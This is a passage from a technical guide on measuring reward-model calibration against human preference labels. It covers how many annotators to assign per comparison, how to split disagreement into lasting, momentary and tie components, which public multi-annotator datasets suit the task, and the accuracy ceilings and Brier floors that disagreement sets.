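Extra labels help in worlds 1 and 2 because they form more pairs. Ten labels on one comparison make 45 pairs, while two labels on each of five comparisons make five. In world 3, two labels are enough to determine the model's error in a comparison exactly, so all that remains is to learn how the error varies between comparisons. An evaluator who doesn't know which world is closest to the truth could reasonably choose three labels per comparison, which is never the worst choice in the table for item-level error.

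This calculation assumes that new comparisons are free. If a new comparison costs r times as much as a label, the best k for the diagram is √(r × E[q(1 − q)] / Var(q)), or one if the formula gives less than one. In world 1, the best k is about 2 if a comparison costs as much as a label. Chatbots produce responses cheaply, so r is usually small, but it can be large if specialists have to write the prompts.

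### Studies of the trade-off

Dorner and Hardt (2024) reach the same conclusion about accuracy in *Don’t Label Twice*. They ask how to spend a budget of labels to find the more accurate of two binary classifiers, where the correct answer is the one most of the population would choose. They prove that for large enough budgets, one label per item gives the best chance of picking the right classifier. One label was also consistently best in their numerical checks of nearly five billion combinations of settings.

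With a 70/30 split, a single label is right 70% of the time and wrong 30%, a margin of 0.40 in favor of the better classifier. A majority of three is right 78.4% of the time, which raises the margin to 0.568, or 1.42 times as much. Putting those three labels on three different items instead reduces the noise by a factor of √3, about 1.73, which is a larger improvement. Dorner and Hardt list exceptions, such as expensive items, or labelling errors that systematically favor the worse classifier.

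In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) seem to give the opposite advice. They fitted a simulator to five datasets of toxicity, safety and job-related posts, then varied the number of annotators per item from 1 to 500. For accuracy, one or two annotators usually worked best. For the distance between whole distributions of answers, the best number was much higher. On the toxicity data, comparing two models reliably by accuracy took 2,500 labels, with one annotator per comment. Comparing them by distributional distance took 1,000 labels, with 120 annotators on each of about eight comments.

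Eight comments can be enough in this simulator because the worse model gets the same proportion of noise on every item. A real reward model may be accurate about cooking and badly wrong about law, so we would learn little about it from eight prompts. Each simulated model also gives as many responses per item as there are annotators, so adding annotators makes the estimates more precise for the models as well as the people. A reward model outputs its probability directly, so it doesn't need repeated sampling.

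Korn and Welty (2026) summarize the same work in *Building better AI benchmarks* and conclude that the usual three to five raters are often too few and that evaluators often need more than ten. That advice is sound for comparing raw vote distributions, but it doesn't apply to the average squared error, because correcting for sampling noise makes the estimate unbiased even with two labels.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measures how much each additional vote on an item improves predictions of an annotator panel's votes, mostly on emotion labels. On one dataset, the first additional vote lowered the log loss by 0.583 and the second by 0.221. The pattern was similar on two others. With a fixed budget, spreading votes over many items beat concentrating them on a few in all 15 conditions, 14 of them with statistical significance. This supports broad coverage for predicting the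 panel's votes, but it can't be used to choose how many repeated labels to collect for measuring item-level error.

### What takes more than two labels

Two labels per comparison are enough to estimate the average and variance of the agreement rate q, but not its whole distribution. Ahdritz and colleagues show that k labels give estimates of the first k moments, meaning the averages of q, q² and so on up to q^k. Two labels are therefore enough to split the Brier score, but may not be enough to tell how many comparisons are close to unanimous.

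Consider a fourth world, where all annotators prefer A in 31% of comparisons and 57% of annotators prefer A in the rest. Up to rounding, the average rate is 0.7 and the variance is 0.04, as in world 1, so two labels per comparison can't distinguish the two worlds. With three labels, all three annotators choose A in 42.7% of comparisons in world 1 and 43.4% in world 4, and an evaluator would need more than 20,000 comparisons to detect this difference reliably. With ten labels, all ten annotators choose A in 17% of comparisons in world 1 and 31% in world 4, so 200 comparisons are enough.

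Estimating q in one particular comparison takes many more labels, because there is nothing to average over except the annotators. The standard error is √(q(1 − q)/k). For q near 0.5:

| Labels on the comparison | Standard error of q |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 25 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.05 |

Five votes are too few to distinguish an even split from a 70/30 majority. A developer who wants to know whether one sensitive answer divides the public should run a survey about that answer instead of adding a few votes to each of thousands of comparisons.

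### A large set with a random subset of repeats

Most evaluations need both a reliability diagram and an estimate of item-level error. The evaluator can get both by collecting one label for each of many comparisons and extra labels for a random subset.

With 10,000 labels, for example, the evaluator could label 8,000 comparisons once, then collect two more labels on each of 1,000 chosen at random from them. The diagram uses the first label of all 8,000 comparisons. With ten bins and rates near 0.65, its noise floor is about 0.013, compared with 0.012 if all 10,000 labels had gone to different comparisons. The 1,000 comparisons with three labels give an estimate of the item-level error with a standard error between 0.004 and 0.006 in worlds 1 to 3. To estimate how many comparisons are close to unanimous as well, the evaluator could collect ten labels on each of another 200 random comparisons,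 which would take 2,000 more labels.

A small pilot can help choose how many comparisons to label and how many annotators to assign to each. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a study that paid crowdworkers to help evaluate explanations of neurons in a neural network. The researchers plotted expected error against cost for different numbers of raters per input. With about $0.70 to spend per explanation, they chose 90 inputs with two raters each.

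The subset has to be random, because relabeling only the cases that look wrong biases the estimates. Suppose the evaluator relabels only the comparisons where the first annotator rejected the model's favored response. In world 1, five sixths of these comparisons have an even split, compared with half of the whole file. The average product would be 0.093 instead of 0.04, so the evaluator would report more than twice the true item-level error. In world 2, pairwise agreement would appear to be 0.30 instead of 0.58.

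An evaluator can still collect repeated labels for a larger share of some kinds of comparison than others, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the labels and every comparison has a known chance of selection. If programming comparisons have a 20% chance of selection and poetry comparisons have a 5% chance, each selected programming comparison gets a weight of 5 in the average and each selected poetry comparison gets a weight of 20.

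A similar problem arises if a project collects a third label only when the first two annotators disagree, because every comparison with three labels is then contested. The evaluator should use only the first two labels of each comparison.

Annotators must not see each other's labels, because the derivation of the product assumes independent labels. If one in five second annotators copies the first label, the average product rises by a fifth of the disagreement term. In world 2 that is 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.042, so a model with no item-level error would look like the model in world 1. Discussion before voting has the same effect. Asking one person twice doesn't help either, because it measures that person's consistency rather than agreement within the pool.

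The repeats should also come from many annotators, assigned at random. If the same two people label the whole subset, their habits affect every product, and even 1,000 comparisons reflect only two people's tastes. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that evaluators need a larger budget once they account for each rater's behavior across items. The best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 in one comparison on chatbot safety data and from 9 to 20 on toxicity data. Those figures are for comparing two models with other measures, so they don't set a target for preference data, but they show that standard errors calculated without accounting for annotators' habits can be too small.

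### Datasets with several labels per comparison

An evaluator who can't afford new labels can look for a public dataset that keeps each person's choice. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) looked for such datasets to compare groups of annotators and concluded that they are scarce. Two of the four Jha examined were unusable for that comparison. The counts below come from Jha, Halpern et al., and Li et al.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Labels on each | Use for measuring item-level error |
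|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 10,461 | 4 people | Yes, separately for crowdworkers and experts |
| HelpSteer2, individual annotations | 21,000 | 3.5 people on average | Yes, after checking for exclusions |
| Reddit TL;DR, repeated part | 3,217 | 7.56 people on average | Yes, for summaries |
| PandaLM test set | about 1,000 | 3 people | Yes, if the separate votes are available |
| MT-Bench, items that both groups judged | 292 | at least 2 people | Yes, but with a large standard error |
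| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 model-based scores | No |
| PRISM | any number | 1 person | No |

MultiPref is the most convenient dataset because two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale. The evaluator can multiply the reward model's errors against the two crowdworkers' labels to measure its distance from the crowd's agreement rate, then do the same for the experts. Multiplying an error against a crowdworker's label by one against an expert's would mix two different values of q.

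The version of HelpSteer2 that Jha describes has aggregated scores for each response, without annotator identities or choices between two responses, so it can't be used for the two-label estimate. Halpern and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues worked with HelpSteer2 data that has several annotations per comparison. Before using such data, the evaluator should check whether it includes the high-disagreement comparisons that the published dataset leaves out, because pairwise agreement would be too high without them.

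Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, already resembles the recommended design because most of its comparisons have one label and a small share have many. The evaluator still needs to find out how the project chose the comparisons with many labels. If the choice wasn't random, the item-level error measured on those comparisons may not apply to the rest.

PRISM can't provide repeated labels because each participant had their own conversation, so no two people judged the same responses. PersonalLLM has many repeated labels, but they come from models, so using them would measure how well a reward model predicts other models.

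Among the newer datasets, HelpSteer3 has several annotators per comparison. In *IndoPref* (2025), a dataset of Indonesian preferences, two independent groups of native speakers rated the relevance and fluency of each response and picked the best response to each prompt. The reported agreement between the groups is 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. These figures measure agreement on the ratings, not on the choice of best response, so they can't replace the pairwise agreement in the formulas. To calculate pairwise agreement, an evaluator needs both groups' original choices, not just the final preference file.

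Halpern and colleagues also report the average share of annotators who chose the majority option, which ranges from 63% in MultiPref to 84% in Reddit TL;DR. These averages are hard to compare because small panels inflate the majority share. If four annotators each voted by coin toss, the average majority share would be 69%. MultiPref's 63% is even lower, perhaps because of how the calculation treats ties.

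### Repeated labels or more comparisons for training

Developers face the same choice when they collect training data. Li and colleagues compared two ways to divide about 50,000 labels when training language-model judges: ten labels on each of 5,000 prompts, or one on each of 50,000. With ten labels per prompt, they trained the judge to write the vote share as a number. With single labels, they used reinforcement learning and rewarded the judge with a Brier or log score. They then measured the mean squared distance between each judge's probabilities and the vote shares on 1,000 other prompts with ten labels each.

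| Training data | Method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 prompts, 10 labels each | Write the vote share | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| 5,000 prompts, 10 labels each | Write reasoning, then the vote share | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| 50,000 prompts, 1 label each | Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| 50,000 prompts, 1 label each | Log reward | 0.093 | 0.119 |

Single labels with the Brier reward gave the best result for both models. Li and colleagues conclude that the benefit of varied prompts outweighed the noise in the labels. With the log reward, though, single labels did worse on Qwen than either method trained on vote shares.

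The comparison in the table varies both the data and the training method. To separate their effects, Li and colleagues also trained Qwen with the Brier reward on the 5,000 prompts with ten labels. This judge improved on the untrained model but did worse than the judges trained on 50,000 single labels. That supports their explanation, although ten times as many prompts also means ten times as many training steps per pass through the data.

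All the distances in the table include sampling noise from the ten votes. The noise adds at most 0.25/10 = 0.025, so the best Gemma judge's true item-level error is between about 0.051 and 0.076. The noise is the same for every judge, so it can't explain the differences between them.

A more serious limitation is that Gemini personas, not people, supplied both the training labels and these test labels. When Li and colleagues tested the judges on PandaLM, where three human experts labelled each item, single labels had a much smaller advantage. The Gemma judge trained with the Brier reward matched the human majority 73.2% of the time, against 72.5% for the judge that wrote its reasoning and then the vote share. For Qwen the figures were 73.0% and 71.9%. With about 1,000 items, gaps this small could be due to chance, and agreement with a majority is a poor test of whether a predicted probability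 matches q. Until someone repeats the experiment with human labels and measures item-level error, a sensible default is to train on single labels and save the repeated ones for testing.

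## Find out what the disagreement consists of

Labels from several people show how often annotators disagree, but not why. If annotators split evenly between A and B, half of them may always prefer A while the other half always prefer B (*lasting differences* between people). Each person may instead waver and choose differently on another day (*momentary inconsistency* within a person). Or they may all find the responses equally good and pick one only because the form has no "about equal" option (*forced ties*). Most datasets probably contain all three.

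### What a model could predict if it knew the annotator

A model that knows who the annotator is can predict lasting differences, but no model can predict a whim. To put this in symbols, let q_z be the probability that annotator z chooses A in a particular comparison, over all the occasions when we might ask. The agreement rate q is the average of q_z over the pool, and the disagreement term of the Brier score splits in two:

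q(1 − q) = Var(q_z) + average of q_z(1 − q_z)

The first term on the right comes from lasting differences between people, and the second comes from inconsistency, including the random choices of people who see no difference between the two responses.

When annotators split evenly on a comparison (q = 0.5), a reward model that isn't given the annotator's identity can do no better than predict 0.5, for a Brier score of 0.25. If each annotator would always give the same label, a model given the annotator's identity could predict 1 for half of them and 0 for the rest, and score zero. If each annotator would instead choose either response half the time, that model would also have to predict 0.5, so the identity wouldn't improve its score. Predicting 0.5 is calibrated in both cases, so a reliability diagram doesn't help a developer decide whether to build a reward model that adapts to individual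 users.

### Three explanations for the same labels

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out which kinds of labels can separate these explanations. They code a choice of A as +1, a choice of B as −1 and no preference as 0, and describe each comparison with three numbers:

- μ is the average preference. With forced choices it equals 2q − 1, so it is 0 for an even split and 1 when everyone chooses A.
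- τ is the lasting disagreement. It is the variance, across people, of each person's average answer, and equals 4 × Var(q_z).
- α is the share of answers that would be "no preference" if the form allowed it.

They assume that someone with no preference who has to choose tosses a fair coin. Forced choices from anonymous annotators then determine μ and nothing else. Any combination of τ and α is possible as long as α is at most 1 − |μ| and τ is at most 1 − α − μ². Asking a hundred different people about a comparison would give a good estimate of q but leave τ and α just as open. For an even split, the extreme cases are:

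| Explanation | τ | α | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with their own earlier choice | People choose "about equal" if they can |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half always choose A, half always choose B | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone wavers | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Everyone finds the responses equal | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A developer might personalise the chatbot in the first case, treat the disagreement as noise in the second, and ask users for more information in the third.

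The last two columns show what the evaluator needs to collect. Two different people disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). One person who answers twice gives two different answers with probability 2 × the average of q_z(1 − q_z). By the formula for the Brier term, the gap between these is 2 × Var(q_z), so

disagreement between people − disagreement within a person = τ/2

The share of people who use an "about equal" option gives α directly.

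Suppose two people disagree 40% of the time, and one person who answers twice gives different answers 15% of the time. The gap is 0.25, so τ = 0.5. When two people disagree 40% of the time, τ can be at most 0.8, so lasting differences between people account for five eighths of the disagreement. A model that knew the annotator could remove 0.125 of the 0.20 Brier term, leaving 0.075.

The 15% inconsistency may come from wavering, forced ties or both. People who see no difference contradict themselves half the time, so forced ties would explain all of it if they made up 30% of comparisons (α = 0.30). To estimate α, the evaluator can give another random group of annotators an "about equal" option and measure how often they use it. If they never use it, wavering explains all the inconsistency.

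The gap formula also holds for averages over many comparisons, so it is enough to have two people label each comparison in a random subset and have one of them label it again. With 500 such comparisons, the standard error of τ in this example is about 0.05.

Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic labels generated from their own assumptions. With 512 anonymous labels per comparison, a decision rule was close to chance at telling the three cases apart. With both repeats and an abstain option, the rule could identify all three. These tests check the algebra, but not whether people behave as assumed.

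Two of the assumptions are doubtful in practice. The formula treats a person's two answers as independent given that person's tendencies, but someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it, which makes τ look too large. People also use tie options very differently. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), one rater who compared translations never called a tie, while another called 15 in 50 items. The measured α therefore depends on how readily the raters call ties, as well as on the responses.

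### How much of the lasting part a model can use

A model can use lasting differences between annotators only if it can learn them from its data. Raj's adjustment for each annotator, for example, needs several ratings from that person. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English could replace those ratings. Only gender had a significant effect after correction for multiple tests, and it explained just 1.8% of the variation in how generously people rate.

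*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested personalisation on real people. Two years after the original study, 530 PRISM participants returned and talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which. The first was a generic model, and the second had a description of the participant in its prompt. The third was trained on everyone's PRISM preferences together, and the fourth on the same data with a learned representation of each person. Participants preferred the third and fourth chatbots to the other two, but the one with learned representations was only marginally better than the one without.

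People's tastes may still differ more than this suggests. Two years is long enough for tastes to change, and the training method may have missed real differences. The pooled model could also pick up some of these differences from the prompts, because people with different tastes tend to ask about different things. Still, a large τ doesn't guarantee that personalisation will help much.

### Reasons for disagreement

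Reading the contested comparisons can suggest what people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues coded samples from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 by hand, allowing several causes for each comparison:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with several valid interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
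| Factual errors and other defects | 14% | 24% |

The study attributes most disagreement to individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. The causes it gives are plausible, but it had no repeated judgments from the same person, so it can't separate lasting tastes from momentary ones. Someone who prefers the short answer today may prefer the long one next week, and a researcher would code both cases as "length". The same person may also interpret an ambiguous prompt differently on two occasions.

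### Crowdworkers and experts on the same comparisons

Groups of annotators may also differ in lasting ways, and an evaluator can study this without asking anyone twice. MultiPref can be used for this because two crowdworkers and two experts labeled each comparison, with the option to call a tie. The dataset's creators assumed that annotators within a group don't vary, but Jha found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of comparisons. That figure includes cases where only one expert called a tie, so it doesn't measure how often they would pick opposite responses in a forced choice.

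Each group had only two people, so a split left no majority. Jha therefore looked first at the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these and picked opposite winners on 9.2%. In MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts picked opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 similar cases.

Four people from a single pool could produce these reversals by chance, so the reversals alone don't prove that the groups have different tastes. If 80% of a pool prefer A in every comparison and we split four random members into two pairs, the pairs would pick opposite winners in 11% of the comparisons where both are unanimous. An evaluator can check for this by regrouping MultiPref's labels so that each pair has one crowdworker and one expert. If the mixed pairs contradict each other just as often, the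 9.2% isn't evidence that the groups differ.

Jha's experiment with AI judges is better evidence that the groups differ. Three language models judged a sample of the comparisons with the responses in both orders. Where a model gave the same answer both times, it matched the crowdworkers' majority more often than the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. If the two groups were interchangeable, the models should match both about equally well. Jha first suspected that the experts' labels were noisier. That should have made the gap widest for the most consistent judge, but it was narrowest there, so Jha withdrew the explanation and left the cause open. No one has shown that reward models also agree more with crowdworkers, but an evaluator with MultiPref can check by plotting separate reliability diagrams for crowdworkers and experts.

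The results on all 10,461 comparisons depend heavily on how the evaluator turns a split pair into one label:

| Rule for a split pair | Groups' labels differ | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| Call it a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% |
| Take A over B, and either over a tie | 44.9% | 29.8% |
| Take B over a tie, and a tie over A | 36.6% | 9.4% |
| Take A over a tie, and a tie over B | 49.8% | 16.8% |

The share of opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, although the annotators' answers are the same in every row. Under the second rule, if one expert picks A and the other picks B, the experts' label is A. If two crowdworkers both pick B, the two groups are counted as choosing opposite winners. An evaluator who scores each person's label separately doesn't need a rule for split pairs.

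Ranking the six language models by how often they won gave the same order for both groups under three of these four rules. A stable ranking is therefore weak evidence that the individual labels are stable, and calibration depends on them.

### Labels with no stable preference behind them

Some labels may not express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) borrows the idea of *non-attitudes* from survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave seemingly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. People without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The paper distinguishes non-attitudes from *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever catches their attention, and from *measurement artifacts*, such as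 a misunderstood task.

The researchers looked for examples in PRISM, where some participants had rated an identical exchange more than once on a 100-point scale. One participant rated the same routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100, which the researchers classified as a non-attitude. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified this as a constructed preference, since a neutral answer can seem either balanced or evasive. Of 44 inconsistent cases, they counted 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artifacts and 1 genuine but unsettled preference.

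The 57% figure can't be read as the share of all preference labels that are empty, because the researchers chose the 44 cases for having ratings that differed by at least 15 points. In a wider set of 683 pairs of identical or very similar exchanges, 20% differed by that much. These figures also can't go into the formula for τ, because ratings can change without affecting choices. Someone who scores everything 40 points lower on a bad day still prefers the same response.

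A label that reflects no preference need not harm calibration. If nobody has a preference and everyone picks at random, q is 0.5, and a reward model that predicts 0.5 is correct. Ghafouri and colleagues are more worried about answers that depend on irrelevant features, such as wording or presentation order, because a reward model may learn to reward those features. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, they found three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. The same annotator's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

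Dropping inconsistent annotators changes the pool and therefore q. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated content 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who filters annotators this way should include the filter in the definition of the target.

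### Repeats, presentation order and attention checks

An evaluator can measure inconsistency by having some annotators repeat a random sample of their own comparisons. In the three-day repeat test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants couldn't see their earlier choices and preferred the same response again in 68% of comparisons. The other 32% include any cases where they switched to "about the same". In a forced-choice dataset with 32% disagreement within a person, τ could be at most 0.36, because disagreement between people can't exceed 50%. (Each participant judged responses based on their own memories, so the study has no figure for disagreement between people.)

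Waiting a few days before asking annotators again, with many other comparisons in between, seems sensible. After an hour, they may remember what they chose, and after a year, they may have changed their minds for good reasons. Simulated annotators are not yet a substitute for real ones. When Kirk and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o play each participant, it predicted individual judgments far less accurately than people's own consistency would allow.

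Repeating a comparison with the two responses swapped reveals annotators who favor the left or right position. Suppose 10% of annotators always pick the response on the left and the rest are perfectly consistent. The rate at which annotators disagree with themselves is zero if every repeat keeps the original order and 10% if every repeat swaps it. The formula for τ requires the rate in between, 5%, which the evaluator gets by choosing the order at random each time. Comparing the swapped repeats with the unswapped ones then shows how much position matters.

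*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) combines several of these checks. Annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. Their ratings changed by no more than 0.33 points on average. Two annotators differed by at least two points in 16% to 22% of cases, which suggests that much of their disagreement would persist if they rated the pairs again. However, similarity is probably easier to judge consistently than preference.

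The same study included pairs of identical responses to catch careless annotators. When the task allows ties, anyone who strongly prefers one of two identical responses probably isn't reading them. In a forced choice, neither answer is wrong, but the share of annotators who pick the left response still measures position bias.

Passing an attention check doesn't show that someone has stable preferences. The raters in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* missed only 6 of 168 control items, yet agreement between them was low. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass such checks. The evaluator should set exclusion rules before looking at the labels and should never exclude someone for disagreeing with the others, since that would make q look more extreme than it is.

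None of these checks can detect annotators who interpret the question differently from one another but consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both would repeat their choices reliably, and the difference between them would count towards τ. To find out whether this is happening, the evaluator has to ask some annotators to explain their choices.

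Clearer instructions can reduce this kind of disagreement, but they can also be too strict. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend pilot studies, practice rounds and short tasks, and warn against trying to define a vague concept exhaustively. They cite researchers whose rules for classifying violence on television were so strict that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The coders agreed on a classification that few viewers would have accepted. A strict rubric for preference labels can likewise raise agreement among annotators while moving q away from what users prefer.

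## Compute the ceiling that disagreement sets on accuracy and confidence

Disagreement, whatever its causes, limits how often a reward model can match single labels. An evaluator who doesn't know the limit may blame a model for errors that no model could avoid. A good model can exceed the rate at which two annotators agree, though researchers often use that rate as the limit. Vote shares from small panels overestimate the limit because they make people look more united than they are.

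### The best accuracy any model can reach

Suppose 70% of the annotator pool would choose A in a comparison. A model that picks A matches a random annotator's label 70% of the time, and a model that picks B matches it 30% of the time. The best possible result in one comparison is therefore the larger of q and 1 − q, and the best possible accuracy on a dataset is the average of these:

accuracy ceiling = E[max(q, 1 − q)]

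The ceiling is 0.70 in both world 1, where q is 0.9 in half of the comparisons and 0.5 in the rest, and world 2, where q is always 0.7. It is 1 in world 3, where everyone agrees. Statisticians call one minus the ceiling the *Bayes error*.

This ceiling applies to models that aren't given the annotator's identity. Where annotators have lasting differences in preference, a model with that information could exceed the ceiling.

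### Agreement is the lower bound

In world 2, pairwise agreement is 0.58, well below the accuracy ceiling of 0.70, because a second annotator sometimes chooses the minority label, which a good model never predicts.

Write m for the majority's share, the larger of q and 1 − q. Two annotators agree if both side with the majority or both side with the minority, so the agreement in one comparison is

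m² + (1 − m)² = m − (1 − m)(2m − 1)

The subtracted product is never negative because m is at least 0.5, so agreement is at most m. The two are equal only if annotators are unanimous or evenly split on the comparison.

Agreement also gives an upper bound. Doubling the agreement in one comparison and subtracting 1 gives (2m − 1)², so m = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1))/2. The square root flattens as it rises, so when agreement varies between comparisons, the average m is lower than the value this formula gives for the average agreement. For a whole dataset with pairwise agreement A,

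A ≤ accuracy ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1))/2

If A = 0.73, the ceiling lies between 0.73 and 0.84. It is 0.73 if annotators are unanimous in 46% of comparisons and evenly split in the rest. It is 0.84 if every comparison has an 84/16 split. Most real datasets are probably somewhere between these extremes. The range is widest at A = 0.625, where it spans 12.5 percentage points.

Many papers report only *kappa* (κ), which rescales agreement so that 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. When the two responses are shown in random order, two people who guess will agree half the time, so the agreement rate is A = (1 + κ)/2. The accuracy ceiling lies between (1 + κ)/2 and (1 + √κ)/2.

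### Models that beat human agreement

The belief that models can't exceed human agreement is old and persistent. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) made it the main hypothesis, but treated agreement as only an approximate upper bound. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) tested the belief with simulated annotators in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Each item was a single number, and annotators were more likely to label higher numbers 1. Two annotators each labelled half of the 1,000 training items, and both labelled all 100 test items. A logistic regression trained on their labels had an average κ of 0.35 with the annotators, compared with a κ of 0.16 between the annotators themselves.

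For this simulation, the formulas give an expected agreement of 0.587 and an accuracy ceiling of 0.675, which corresponds to a κ of 0.35. The model nearly reached the ceiling, even though a third of its training labels were the less likely choice for their item.

Richie and colleagues then made the task harder by giving the annotators different biases, varying how consistent they were, and hiding from the model a second number that the annotators used. The model still beat human agreement in 46 of 54 combinations. It lost only where the hidden number mattered, and in seven of those eight cases they had also made the model's choices random. The paper cites an earlier review that found 20 real systems with the same advantage over annotators.

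Reward models can also learn the majority's preference from noisy labels. Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 30% of training comparisons. The resulting models still reached 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy, depending on the dataset and model. The swaps mainly moved predicted probabilities towards 0.5 and reversed few predictions.

Even so, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) treats agreement between experts as a practical upper bound. Three experts labelled each of its 5,651 comparisons of research reports, and they agreed with each other 71.4% of the time. The paper's model reached 65.68%, and the paper concludes that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous comparisons.

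That conclusion may be right, but the agreement figure doesn't establish it. With A = 0.714, the accuracy ceiling against single labels is between 0.714 and 0.827. Disagreement could therefore explain from half to five sixths of the model's errors, and the model may have between 6 and 17 percentage points left to gain. If the test labels are majority votes, it may have even more to gain.

### From accuracy to confidence

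A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, so its average confidence can't exceed the accuracy ceiling. If A = 0.73, a reward model with an average confidence of 0.88 must be overconfident, whatever the individual labels are.

When labels are available, comparing average confidence with accuracy is a stronger test than comparing it with the ceiling. The ceiling is useful when a developer has run the model on thousands of unlabelled comparisons and knows the agreement rate from a smaller sample of the same kind. An average confidence below the ceiling doesn't show that the model is calibrated, because it may still exceed the model's accuracy.

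Agreement between annotators allows a stricter check, which also needs no new labels. For each comparison, the evaluator computes p² + (1 − p)², the chance that two annotators would agree if a fraction p of annotators preferred one response and the rest preferred the other. If the model is calibrated, the average of this quantity over all comparisons can't exceed A. Among comparisons with the same prediction, the true fractions average p, and any spread around p makes the true agreement higher than the formula gives.

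Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.60 in half of the comparisons and 0.99 in the other half, and A = 0.73. Its average confidence is 0.795, which is below the highest possible ceiling of 0.84. But its predictions imply an agreement of 0.75, so the model is miscalibrated. (Both figures come from samples, so a gap this small needs a large sample to be convincing.)

For a calibrated model, the shortfall equals twice the item-level error. In world 1, a model that always predicts 0.7 implies an agreement of 0.58, but the true agreement is 0.66. Half of this 0.08 shortfall is 0.04, which is the item-level error that the reliability diagram doesn't show.

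### Floors for the Brier score and log loss

The disagreement term of the Brier score, which is half the rate at which two annotators disagree, is also the lowest score any model can expect:

Brier floor = (1 − A)/2

With A = 0.73, no model can have an expected Brier score below 0.135. This floor depends only on A, unlike the accuracy ceiling. A model that scores 0.16 has an item-level error of 0.16 − 0.135 = 0.025.

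The log loss also has a floor, the average of −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which a model reaches by predicting q in every comparison. Agreement determines only a range for this floor. With A = 0.73, the floor is 0.37 if comparisons are either unanimous or evenly split, and 0.44 if they all have the same 84/16 majority. A model with a log loss of 0.45 could therefore be almost at the floor or have clear room to improve.

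Disagreement doesn't limit how low the true ECE can be, because a model that predicts q exactly is calibrated however divided people are. It only adds sampling noise to the measured ECE, so it doesn't explain a large ECE on a large test set.

### Small panels exaggerate agreement

The ceiling would be easy to calculate if we knew every q. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) proposes estimating the Bayes error by averaging the smaller of q and 1 − q over all items, which requires neither a trained model nor the items themselves. The estimate is unbiased if the values of q are exact. In practice, the evaluator has only vote shares, and using them in place of q makes the ceiling too high.

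Consider a comparison that every annotator decides by tossing a coin. Three votes end 3–0 a quarter of the time and 2–1 otherwise, so the expected majority share is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.75. The true ceiling is 0.50. The table gives the expected majority share for other comparisons and panel sizes:

| Annotators | q = 0.5 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
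| 5 | 0.6875 | 0.746 | 0.902 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| True ceiling | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The bias arises because the calculation always takes the larger share, even when the wrong response is ahead by chance. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) prove in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* that, on average, the estimated Bayes error is never too high, so the estimated ceiling is never too low. They also show that with k votes per item, the bias shrinks roughly as 1/k for clear majorities but only as 1/√k for even splits. Preference data have many near-even splits, so they need more votes per item than labels for photographs of cats and dogs.

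Pairwise agreement doesn't have this problem if the evaluator counts pairs of different annotators. When a votes go to A and b votes go to B, the unbiased estimate for that comparison is

[a(a − 1) + b(b − 1)] / [(a + b)(a + b − 1)]

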